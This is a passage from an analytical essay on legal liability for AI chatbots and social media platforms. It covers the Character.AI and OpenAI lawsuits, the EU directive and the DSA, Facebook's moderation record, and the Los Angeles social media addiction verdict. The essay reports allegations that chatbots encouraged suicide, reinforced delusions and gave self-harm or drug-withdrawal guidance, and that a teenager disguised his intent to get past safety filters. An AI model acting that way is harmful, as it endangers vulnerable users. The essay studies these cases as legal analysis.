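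Courts had also long refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. They rejected strict liability claims over Dungeons & Dragons books and over a video game that had allegedly inspired a player to stab someone. If a publisher were strictly liable for whatever readers did with its books, it would publish far fewer of them. This objection to strict liability looks stronger for a chatbot, which produces words, than for a program that controls a car's brakes.

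By the early 2020s some judges had begun to distinguish how an app works from the ideas it conveys. In 2022 a Florida trial court heard a claim that the Lyft app had distracted a driver, who then hit the plaintiff. The court held that the app was a product for that claim, because the alleged defect was in the app itself, not in any idea it conveyed. In social media cases, one California judge thought Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge compared particular features of the platforms to tangible goods. That approach later helped bring such a case to a verdict.

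### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after ten months of conversations on Character.AI, mostly with chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the companies' requests to dismiss the case (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025). At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

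The companies' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. The judge agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights. But the company had defended the output mostly by analogy to video game characters and people on social media, and had not explained why words that a language model strings together express anything. The judge was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, so the companies could have raised the defence again later with more evidence.

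To decide whether the app was a product, the judge separated the complaint's objections to content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from its objections to design. The complaint alleged that the app did not check users' ages, offered no way to report a problem or exclude indecent material, and had chatbots that stammered and said "uhm" like people. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. She therefore concluded that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not insofar as they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

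The complaint used the tactic described above. Age checks and reporting buttons are old technology, so it did not require anyone to know how to make a language model behave well. The allegation about human mannerisms is the hardest to classify as design or speech, because a stammer is both a design choice and a way of saying something. If the case had gone to trial, the jury might have had to decide whether the boy died because of a missing age check or because of what a character said to him, and it is not obvious how anyone would separate the two.

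The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida also allowed the claims against Google to proceed. Garcia alleged that Google had invented the underlying model and supplied the computing infrastructure, and the judge held that this could make Google liable as the maker of a component part. Courts have long treated tyre and brake suppliers this way, so a victim may still have someone to sue when the supply chain is long. Nissenbaum feared that "many hands" might leave victims with nobody to sue.

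Google's own safety research counted against it. According to the complaint, Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, on safety grounds, and its employees had warned that users might read too much into a model's text. The judge held that these allegations could support an inference that Google actually knew the product was defective. Character Technologies' alleged awareness of the risks helped to establish a duty of care, since releasing the app had created a foreseeable danger that the company could control. Technical work that identifies a danger can therefore make a firm easier to sue. This is fair to victims, but it may make some lawyers want researchers to write less down.

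The claim for failure to warn also survived, because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. That was enough at this stage, although the companies objected that she had not shown she was in the habit of reading warnings or restricting his use of technology.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, treats the decision as a sign that courts are extending a design-centred analysis from social media to AI. The law professor Eric Goldman was more sceptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggesting that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The decision was one trial judge's preliminary ruling, so it does not bind other courts. The parties settled in January 2026, before any jury had heard the evidence or any appeal court had reviewed the product ruling.

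### The suits against OpenAI

The best-known of the other cases concerns Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI* recounts that he started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024. His parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. One of their arguments, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), is that ChatGPT was not as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI will probably rely on *Soule* to reply that ordinary people have no settled idea of how a language model should perform, and the parents will probably answer that anyone knows a study aid shouldn't help a child to die.

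In a November 2025 filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI's lawyers attributed the harm to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, they said that he had broken the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past the safety filters, and that the model had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied in a statement that the company "tries to find fault in everyone else" (Carrier Management, 2025).

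General Motors made a similar argument when it said that cars were not intended for collisions. Misuse is a good defence in product law when the maker could not have foreseen it, and a user's own carelessness can reduce the damages. But it is easy to foresee that a distressed teenager would look for ways round a filter. Although the 100 referrals are evidence that OpenAI had a safeguard that often worked, they also suggest that the system could recognise a crisis. If it could, the family can ask why the conversations continued after dozens of warnings, and the fault would look much more like a known defect.

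Raine's case is now one of many. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court in San Francisco coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' summary of eight of these cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, so better protection for children would not have addressed all the complaints.

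The proceeding was still growing in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports four more private suits filed in San Francisco in one day, which the lawyers expect to join it. Tech Justice Law (2026), the group behind the new suits, says one concerns the death of a fifteen-year-old. In a separate suit, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the epilepsy drug that was keeping her alive. They accuse it of, in effect, practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

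Foreseeability is central when a user has hurt someone else. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But negligence law requires a firm to foresee only the kind of harm, not the particular event. Still, courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime, so OpenAI has a better argument here than in Raine's case.

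### The states' claims about what OpenAI promised

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight states that sued in October coordinated their suits and share lawyers. According to Bernard and Hendrix, their main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of AI agents.

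A deception claim avoids most of the difficulties in a design-defect case. The states have to show that what OpenAI told consumers was misleading, but they don't have to establish that ChatGPT is a product or describe a better one. If nobody knows how to stop a chatbot from encouraging delusions, OpenAI has a good defense against the claim that it should have built a safer chatbot, but it had less excuse for calling the existing one safe.

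The claim also makes the company's internal affairs relevant. The states cite OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status, an unkept pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and whistleblowers' accounts of hurried releases. This evidence bears directly on whether the company believed its own assurances, while similar evidence would be background in a dispute about a steering shaft.

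In its reply, OpenAI told reporters that "no system can be perfect" but that it would keep adding safeguards to its existing parental controls and break reminders. It also asked for policies covering the whole industry and "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Both points may be right, but neither addresses the charge that OpenAI misled people.

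The states want penalties, damages and orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to limit work on AI models that improve themselves, unless someone can show that such models act in line with human values. That remedy would reverse the usual effect of an unsolved problem by making the lack of a solution a reason not to go ahead. It is doubtful that a state consumer-protection law can support such an order.

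### When the company fixes the problem afterwards

After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT, and alerts for parents when the system flags a teenager as possibly in distress. A jury in an American federal court might never hear about these changes, though most people would take them as evidence that a safer design had been possible. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a claimant from using later repairs to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. The usual justification is that firms would put off repairs if those repairs could be used to prove fault.

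One of the rule's exceptions matters a good deal for unsolved problems. If a firm disputes that a precaution was feasible, the claimant may use a later repair to show that it was. A company that tells the jury nobody could have built the safeguard in April risks letting in evidence that it launched the safeguard in September. It can avoid this risk by conceding that the safeguard was feasible, but that means admitting the defect was fixable.

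Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts, where the protection is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that California's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer would not risk more injuries and lawsuits by leaving a danger in place just to keep evidence from a jury. The Raines can therefore try to use the parental controls to support their strict liability claim, but not to prove negligence.

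### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, settles the question that *Garcia* resolved only in part. It defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs on a company's servers. The directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. A chatbot released earlier can also fall under it after a substantial update, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as newly marketed.

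A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard is closer to the consumer-expectations test than to the risk-utility test, and claimants do not have to propose an alternative design. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data, but not purely financial losses. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses their money, a loss that JPMorgan, for example, leaves with the customer.

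Several provisions address the difficulty of getting evidence from the company that has it. If a claimant has a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a claimant who shows that it is likely can have it presumed. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. For language models, the presumption based on technical complexity could matter more than the others, because even the makers often cannot explain a given answer.

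The directive also gives a company a defence against liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the company marketed the product or while it still controlled it. Member states may exclude this defence for some kinds of product.

The European defence concerns the discovery of a defect, and a company may discover a defect long before it can fix it. The chatbot company in the example knows that its model encourages people in crisis, and has even put a price on the harm. The lack of a working safeguard could defeat an American claim that depends on an alternative design, but it would not give the company the European defence. The company also keeps control of the chatbot by running it on its own servers, so it cannot rely for long on what was unknown at launch. It could still argue that nobody is entitled to expect a degree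 of safety that no developer can provide. European courts will have to decide how far to accept that argument, and I expect them to be less receptive when the victim is a child.

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges would have to interpret the older law to fit the directive as far as its wording allows, and the claimant might have to seek compensation from the state instead. For the first few years, a company's liability may therefore depend on where in Europe the user lives.

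### A proposed American statute

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would also settle whether AI systems are products. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would classify them as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue their developers in federal court. Claimants could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Unlike the European directive, the bill would cover financial and reputational injury.

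Its unusually broad definition of "design" covers the choice of training data, the testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A developer could not argue that a behaviour fell outside the design merely because no engineer had put it there.

The bill is less clear about unsolved problems. For a negligence claim, a claimant who alleges a defective design must prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A separate provision makes developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products even if they took all possible care. It is unclear whether the claimant must prove an alternative design there too. If no alternative is required, a developer could be liable for a fault that nobody knew how to fix, whereas requiring one would mean that the strict liability provision adds little in design cases. Courts would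 probably take years to settle this unless Congress resolved it first.

Other parts of the bill are relevant to arguments OpenAI is making now. Developers would be responsible for misuse they could reasonably foresee, and could not use their terms and conditions to waive a user's rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. Complying with safety regulations would count in a developer's favour but would not automatically shield it from liability. Courts would presume that a risk was not obvious to a user under 18, which would make it harder to excuse a missing warning.

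Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) opposes the bill, arguing that it would set back American AI and the economy. A narrower objection is that the bill would apply to harms that occurred before it became law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this raises questions of fairness and due process. The bill was still with the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat published a separate draft to make it easier to sue AI developers. For now, American claimants depend on what state law and individual judges will allow.

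## Did the promise of automated moderation delay platform accountability?

People can sue a chatbot's maker over the chatbot's words because the maker's own system produced them. Social media companies mostly carry other people's words, and since 1996 American law has protected them from most claims over those words. Each company has therefore largely decided for itself how much to spend on moderation, the work of finding and dealing with posts that break the law or its own rules. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told Congress that AI would eventually be able to do much of this work for hate speech.

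### Why the law left moderation to the platforms

In the early 1990s, moderating content could increase an American online service's legal liability. Judges treated a service that didn't screen users' posts much like a bookshop, which is not normally liable for what its books say. But in 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, which screened its message boards, was liable as a publisher for a user's libel.

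Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, worried that such lawsuits would hold back the internet. The Guardian's *Silicon Valley's business model is incompatible with the moderation of online horror* (2024) recounts how they added 26 words, now the core of Section 230, to a law passed in 1996. Those words bar anyone from treating an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. A companion provision protects services that remove material in good faith. Exceptions include federal crimes and copyright.

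Under Section 230, a platform can leave a hateful post up or take it down, and it usually owes nobody damages either way. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the law, hoped this would encourage services to moderate, and many did. But the law sets no minimum standard, and courts have protected services that knew about a harmful post and did nothing. Claimants have since had more success when they complain about a platform's design.

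Copyright owners were in a stronger position, because a separate law protects a platform only if it removes infringing material when they ask. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) describes how YouTube began experimenting with software to find copies in 2006, as legal pressure from media companies grew. This led to Content ID, which compares uploads with songs and films that the owners have supplied. An owner can have a matching video taken down or collect part of its advertising revenue. This history suggests that the threat of a lawsuit affected which problems YouTube's engineers worked on first. It doesn't prove that YouTube could have dealt with hate speech just as early, because hate speech is much harder to recognise than a copied song.

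### "Five to 10" years

Zuckerberg testified before two Senate committees on 10 April 2018. He said that nearly all the ISIS and al-Qaeda material Facebook removed was already flagged by software before anyone saw it. He said hate speech was harder to detect because it depends on nuances of language. He was "optimistic" that AI tools would grasp some of those nuances over "a five to 10 year period", but said the technology was not there yet, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Zuckerberg*. He also promised to have 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of the year, up from about 15,000.

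This was a fair description of an unsolved problem. But nobody could say before 2028 that the forecast had failed, and the senators had no power to penalise Facebook if it did. Zuckerberg mentioned AI about 23 times in five hours, according to an NDTV article, which suggested that this also helped the company dodge awkward questions.

It is hard to show that the forecast delayed any American law. The First Amendment protects most hate speech, so Congress could not have ordered platforms to remove it even if it had not trusted Zuckerberg. Section 230 was already 22 years old at the time of the forecast. In Europe, faith in automation may have made the law stricter. Germany's 2017 law on social media gave platforms as little as 24 hours to remove clearly illegal posts, and Gorwa and colleagues point out that such deadlines in effect force companies to use automated detection. Legislators would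 have had less reason to set these deadlines if they had thought the software useless.

If the promise of AI delayed accountability for Facebook, it was probably because the public and politicians pressed the company less on what it could do with the tools and people it already had. Myanmar is the strongest reason to think this mattered.

### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. People working in the country had warned Facebook for several years that hatred on the platform could contribute to violence. Facebook had few reviewers who could read Burmese.

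The UN Human Rights Council had appointed a three-person Fact-Finding Mission to investigate abuses in Myanmar. In March 2018 its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", and that in Myanmar "social media is Facebook, and Facebook is social media" (Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018)). The mission was more careful in its written report, where it called the role of social media significant and Facebook's response slow and ineffective, but left open how far posts had led to violence. According to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), the mission also used Facebook as evidence, relying partly on a statement posted there to support its findings that the army's leaders had planned ahead and that there was genocidal intent.

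Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, whose *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) states that Facebook paid for the work and BSR kept editorial control. In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, published with the report, Facebook's product policy manager, Warofka (2018), accepted its conclusion that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence. He added that BSR thought the company was now taking the right steps. The press treated Warofka's admission as a confession, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the report "anodyne".

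*Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, BSR's summary of its work, describes a population still learning to navigate online information and a minority of users trying to incite violence. Both points are true, but they put users in much the same position as the careless drivers of the 1930s.

Zuckerberg gave the senators an institutional explanation and a technical one. Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook's Problems?* reports that he admitted the company had been ill-prepared to prevent misuse of its platform and promised to hire dozens more Burmese speakers. He also said that until the software was ready, there would be a "higher error rate" in flagging hate speech than he was comfortable with.

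Automating moderation was technically difficult. Facebook first built its hate speech classifiers for languages such as English and Portuguese. A classifier is a program that learns from examples people have labelled to estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule. Burmese posed an additional problem because many phones in Myanmar encoded the script in a way that did not follow the international standard.

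Facebook's failure to invest is still the better explanation. The company could have hired more Burmese readers to review posts without a classifier. Training a Burmese classifier also requires posts that Burmese readers have labelled, so the shortage of staff helps explain why the software was lacking. After the public controversy, Facebook improved its Burmese classifiers enough to raise takedowns from automated flags by 39% in six months, according to Gorwa and colleagues. That figure doesn't measure how much hate speech remained, but if the company could make that much progress so quickly, at least part of the failure was a known defect.

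The case against Facebook is that it could have removed more of the incitement earlier, though more reviewers might not have saved anyone from an army that had planned its campaign. The company did face some accountability. The UN mission publicly questioned its conduct and damaged its reputation, and Facebook changed its practices. But the mission could not fine Facebook or order it to hire anyone.

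### How to remove 5% of hate speech and report 97%

When Zuckerberg told the senators about terrorist propaganda, he was describing what Facebook calls a proactive rate, the share of removed posts that software found before any user reported them. If software finds S of the removed posts and users report the other U, the rate is S ÷ (S + U). The formula does not include the total amount of hate speech on the platform.

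Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts in a month and the platform removes 5,000 of them. Software found 4,850 of those and users reported the other 150, so the proactive rate is 97%, even though the platform removed only 5% of the hate speech. The other two rows of the table show what happens when the company changes how it handles user reports.

| | Found by software | Reported by users | Total removed | Proactive rate | Share of hate speech removed |
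|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4,850 | 150 | 5,000 | 97% | 5% |
| The company hides the report button | 4,850 | 50 | 4,900 | 99% | 4.9% |
| The company hires reviewers to handle reports | 4,850 | 5,150 | 10,000 | 48.5% | 10% |

The rate measures how the work is divided between software and users. It improves when a company makes reporting harder, and falls by half when the company hires reviewers and removes twice as much. A company that publishes the rate as its main result has adopted a technical framing without arguing for one, because the rate makes better software look like success and hiring more reviewers look like failure.

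Facebook's real figures had a similar gap. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents in which employees estimated that the company acted on only a few per cent of the hate speech on Facebook. At the time it was publishing proactive rates well over 90%. Both figures could be correct, as in the example. Facebook replied that removals were the wrong thing to count, because it also showed some posts to fewer people without deleting them. It preferred prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts, and said this was falling. Prevalence is a better measure because it counts the posts that software missed, but it depends on the company's own definition of hate speech.

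Even critics can misstate these figures. Gorwa and colleagues write that Facebook can boast of "proactively removing 99.6% of terrorist propaganda", which sounds as if hardly any remained. The figure is almost certainly a percentage of only the propaganda that Facebook removed, as Zuckerberg's was.

### The choices a perfect classifier would leave

Gorwa and colleagues object mainly that that figure conceals the political question of whom to call a terrorist, since Facebook reported takedowns only for ISIS and al-Qaeda. They do not think better engineering would help, because a more accurate classifier still enforces whatever rule it has learned. They cite a Facebook policy that treated all racial categories alike but failed to protect subgroups such as black children. Software that applied this policy without error would still have left those subgroups unprotected.

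Critics also complain that automated decisions are harder to examine, because users rarely learn whether software played a part in a takedown and outside auditors cannot inspect the databases of banned material. They add that errors affect some groups more than others. An early version of Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for "toxicity", rated the single word "Arabs" 63% toxic and "I love führer" 3%. When YouTube automated its search for extremist videos, it took down thousands that activists had uploaded as evidence of atrocities in Syria.

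They worry most that moderation will work so smoothly that people stop arguing about it, as most people have with spam filters. But politicians in America and Europe have argued more about hate speech since 2020. Their point about rules has held up much better than their prediction that public attention would fade.

Tarleton Gillespie, who studies how platforms govern speech, observes in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* that the size of platforms makes AI moderation seem desirable and even inevitable. But he argues that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, it isn't clear that they should.

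### Could people do it instead?

The companies reply that no human workforce could review everything. *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts the daily volume at 500 million tweets and 720,000 hours of video. Watching the video at normal speed would take 90,000 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Reading the tweets at ten seconds each would take another 174,000. Facebook promised 20,000 people in 2018 for all its security and review work.

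Moderation also has to be fast. In March 2019 a terrorist livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, and users tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in 24 hours. Facebook automatically blocked about 1.2 million of these attempts by comparing them with digital fingerprints of about 800 versions of the video. Despite their objections, Gorwa and colleagues accept that platforms now need automation to meet the public's expectations.

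Moderators don't have to read every post. In *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie, 2018), someone at Twitter explains that a one-in-a-million event happens there 500 times a day. If 99.999% of the 500 million daily tweets are harmless, a modest team could review the other 5,000. Software and user reports are needed to find them, and people can then judge the difficult ones. Scale is therefore a good reason to use software for sorting, but a poor excuse for having too few people who can read the language of the flagged posts.

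### Meta turns down the filters

In January 2025, less than seven years into Zuckerberg's five-to-ten-year timeline, Meta (Facebook's parent company) decided to use fewer automated filters. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that scanning for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes and too much content being censored", according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta would keep scanning for serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and rely more on users to report the rest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes, and noted reports that some of those mistakes had censored LGBTQ+ content.

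Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct from Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States while the prevalence of most kinds of violating content stayed largely the same. If so, many of the earlier removals had done little to protect users.

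SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, argues that prevalence probably understates the less serious violations now that Meta filters less. If Meta estimates prevalence from a random sample of what people see, filtering less need not distort the estimate. But a change in the rules can, and Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct in the same month that it reduced filtering. Posts that Meta used to count as hate speech but now permits no longer add to prevalence, however many people see them.

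Zuckerberg's 2018 forecast about the technology may turn out to be right, since the language models of 2026 follow nuance far better than anything Facebook had when he testified. Yet Meta still had to decide how many innocent posts to remove to catch one hateful one, and Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2025 that the company would catch less harmful material than before. Senators could have asked him in 2018 how he meant to make that trade-off, without waiting for the software to improve.

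### Duties in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, holds the largest platforms accountable for how they manage harm overall, rather than liable for each post. Its strictest rules apply to services that about a tenth of the EU's population uses every month. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must also pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and explain their algorithms to regulators. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, because a company has to justify its conduct to a body that can punish it.

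Under the DSA, lacking a good classifier is only a partial defence, because the company must show that it took reasonable measures of every kind. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, which had been seen billions of times in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, which then remained largely unchanged through its first four annual assessments. The suggested remedies include better detection, checks on who is advertising, and more training and resources for human reviewers. Meta can still contest the findings. If a regulator had held such powers over Facebook in Myanmar, the company would have had to explain both its software and its staffing.

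The fines have grown quickly, though none of the three largest concerned hate speech:

- X paid the price of opaque practices, with a fine of €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules. The Commission accepted its proposed corrections the following July, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).
- The shopping site Temu received a €200 million fine in 2026. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for a campaign group, says that it had assessed the risks of online shopping in general and not those of its own service.
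- AliExpress, another shopping site, received a record €550 million fine in July 2026 over unsafe and counterfeit goods. "Scale is not an excuse," said Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as quoted by Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate.

A company can also avoid a fine by making binding promises. Meta did so in November 2026 and has four months to make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

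The companies still write the first account of their own risks, and it can have the same gaps as the proactive rate. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that TikTok had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but they could not tell what share of all AI-generated videos this was. They caution that the reports don't address whether users are safe. Unlike the senators in 2018, the Commission can reject a company's account. According to Sarah K, it called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary".

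The fines do not compensate anyone who was harmed, and Peers notes that the courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue under the DSA. The risk assessments also cover only risks within the EU, so someone in Myanmar who reports a hateful post still depends on how many moderators who read Burmese Meta chooses to employ.

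## Why have lawsuits over platform design gone further than lawsuits over posts?

Section 230 protects an online service from most claims over what its users post. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether it also protected Snap from a claim over a feature the company had built, Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed the phone's speed on a photo or video. Three young men had died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car ran off the road at over 110 mph and hit a tree. One of them had opened the filter shortly before the crash. Many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 mph.

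The parents of two of the men sued Snap, the app's maker, for negligent design. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit revived it. The judges reasoned that a maker has a duty to design a reasonably safe product. Snap could have met this duty, they said, by removing the filter, without checking or changing anything its users wrote. They added that the parents could not blame Snap for showing the men other people's speeding videos.

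Earlier plaintiffs had also complained about design and lost. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), a thirteen-year-old girl joined a social network by claiming to be 18, and a man she met through it later sexually assaulted her. Her mother argued that the site should have checked ages. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a man argued that a dating app lacked basic tools to stop his former boyfriend from using fake profiles to send strangers to the man's home and workplace. In both cases, an appeals court held that the complaint was really about messages between users. The speed filter was different because Snap had made it, and it could tempt a driver to speed even if he never sent the picture to anyone.

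### From a speed filter to an endless feed

The features in the 2026 trials are harder to classify. Infinite scroll keeps loading posts so a feed never ends, and autoplay starts the next video without a tap. The companies built both features, but neither is useful without other people's posts.

The first Los Angeles case to test them was brought by a young woman called K.G.M. in court papers and Kaley by her lawyers. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine or eleven (reports differ), although Instagram's minimum age is 13. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, alleging that their apps had addicted her and worsened her mental health. Meta asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to end the case before trial, arguing that infinite scroll had only led Kaley to watch content that others had made.

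Kuhl refused in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). She accepted that a feature might keep a user watching harmful posts, but held that the company could still be liable for harm from the feature itself. She relied on an earlier California ruling that Section 230 does not bar a claim merely because it would not exist without someone else's content. Not every feature could be challenged, because she had ruled in 2024 that Section 230 protected some of them.

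Meta also argued that the First Amendment protected its choices about how to organise posts. Kuhl replied that endless scrolling affected users whatever the posts were about, so it was unlike a publisher's choice of what to put in a collection. She left a jury to decide whether the features or the posts had harmed Kaley, because that was a question of fact.

### What the jury heard

TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants. Kaley's lawyers, led by Mark Lanier, blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, recommendations and beauty filters. Kaley testified that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had received. She also said that cyberbullying on the apps made her feel bad, but being away from them made her feel worse.

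The lawyers then showed the jury what managers had written. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) quotes one Meta document: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Another recorded that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that YouTube had set itself a "Big Hairy Audacious Goal" of more than a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Mark Zuckerberg denied in his testimony that Meta designed its apps to maximise the time people spend on them.

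Kaley's case needed both the platforms' features and the companies' documents. Her lawyers got it past Section 230 by focusing on features, which the companies had made themselves. But autoplay is meant to keep people watching, whereas nobody at General Motors wanted a steering shaft to hit a driver. To show that a feature was negligent even though it worked as intended, the lawyers had to use the documents to establish what the companies knew about its effect on children.

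The jurors considered two claims against each company, negligence and failure to warn. On Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), they answered yes to seven questions:

1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming Kaley?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
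4. Should it have known that users would not realise this?
5. Did it fail to warn them adequately?
6. Would a reasonable platform have warned them?
7. Was the missing warning a substantial factor in harming Kaley?

The jurors reached the same conclusions about YouTube. Nine of the twelve had to agree, and the votes on liability were 10–2. They voted 9–3 to set compensation at $3 million, with Meta to pay 70% and YouTube 30%.

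The jurors also found clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", which allowed the jury to add punitive damages. Google's lawyer pointed to parental controls and other safety tools, and said users ultimately control how they use their devices. Lanier called the tools "band-aids" that left the burden on users. After about 40 minutes, the jury added another $3 million, with $2.1 million to come from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube.

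Meta's total share, $4.2 million, is about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue. The verdict is expensive because there are so many other plaintiffs. *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (Sunil, 2026) reports more than 3,300 similar suits in California's state courts and around 2,400 in federal court. If Meta owed the same amount in each California suit, it would pay almost $14 billion.

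### What else could have made her ill?

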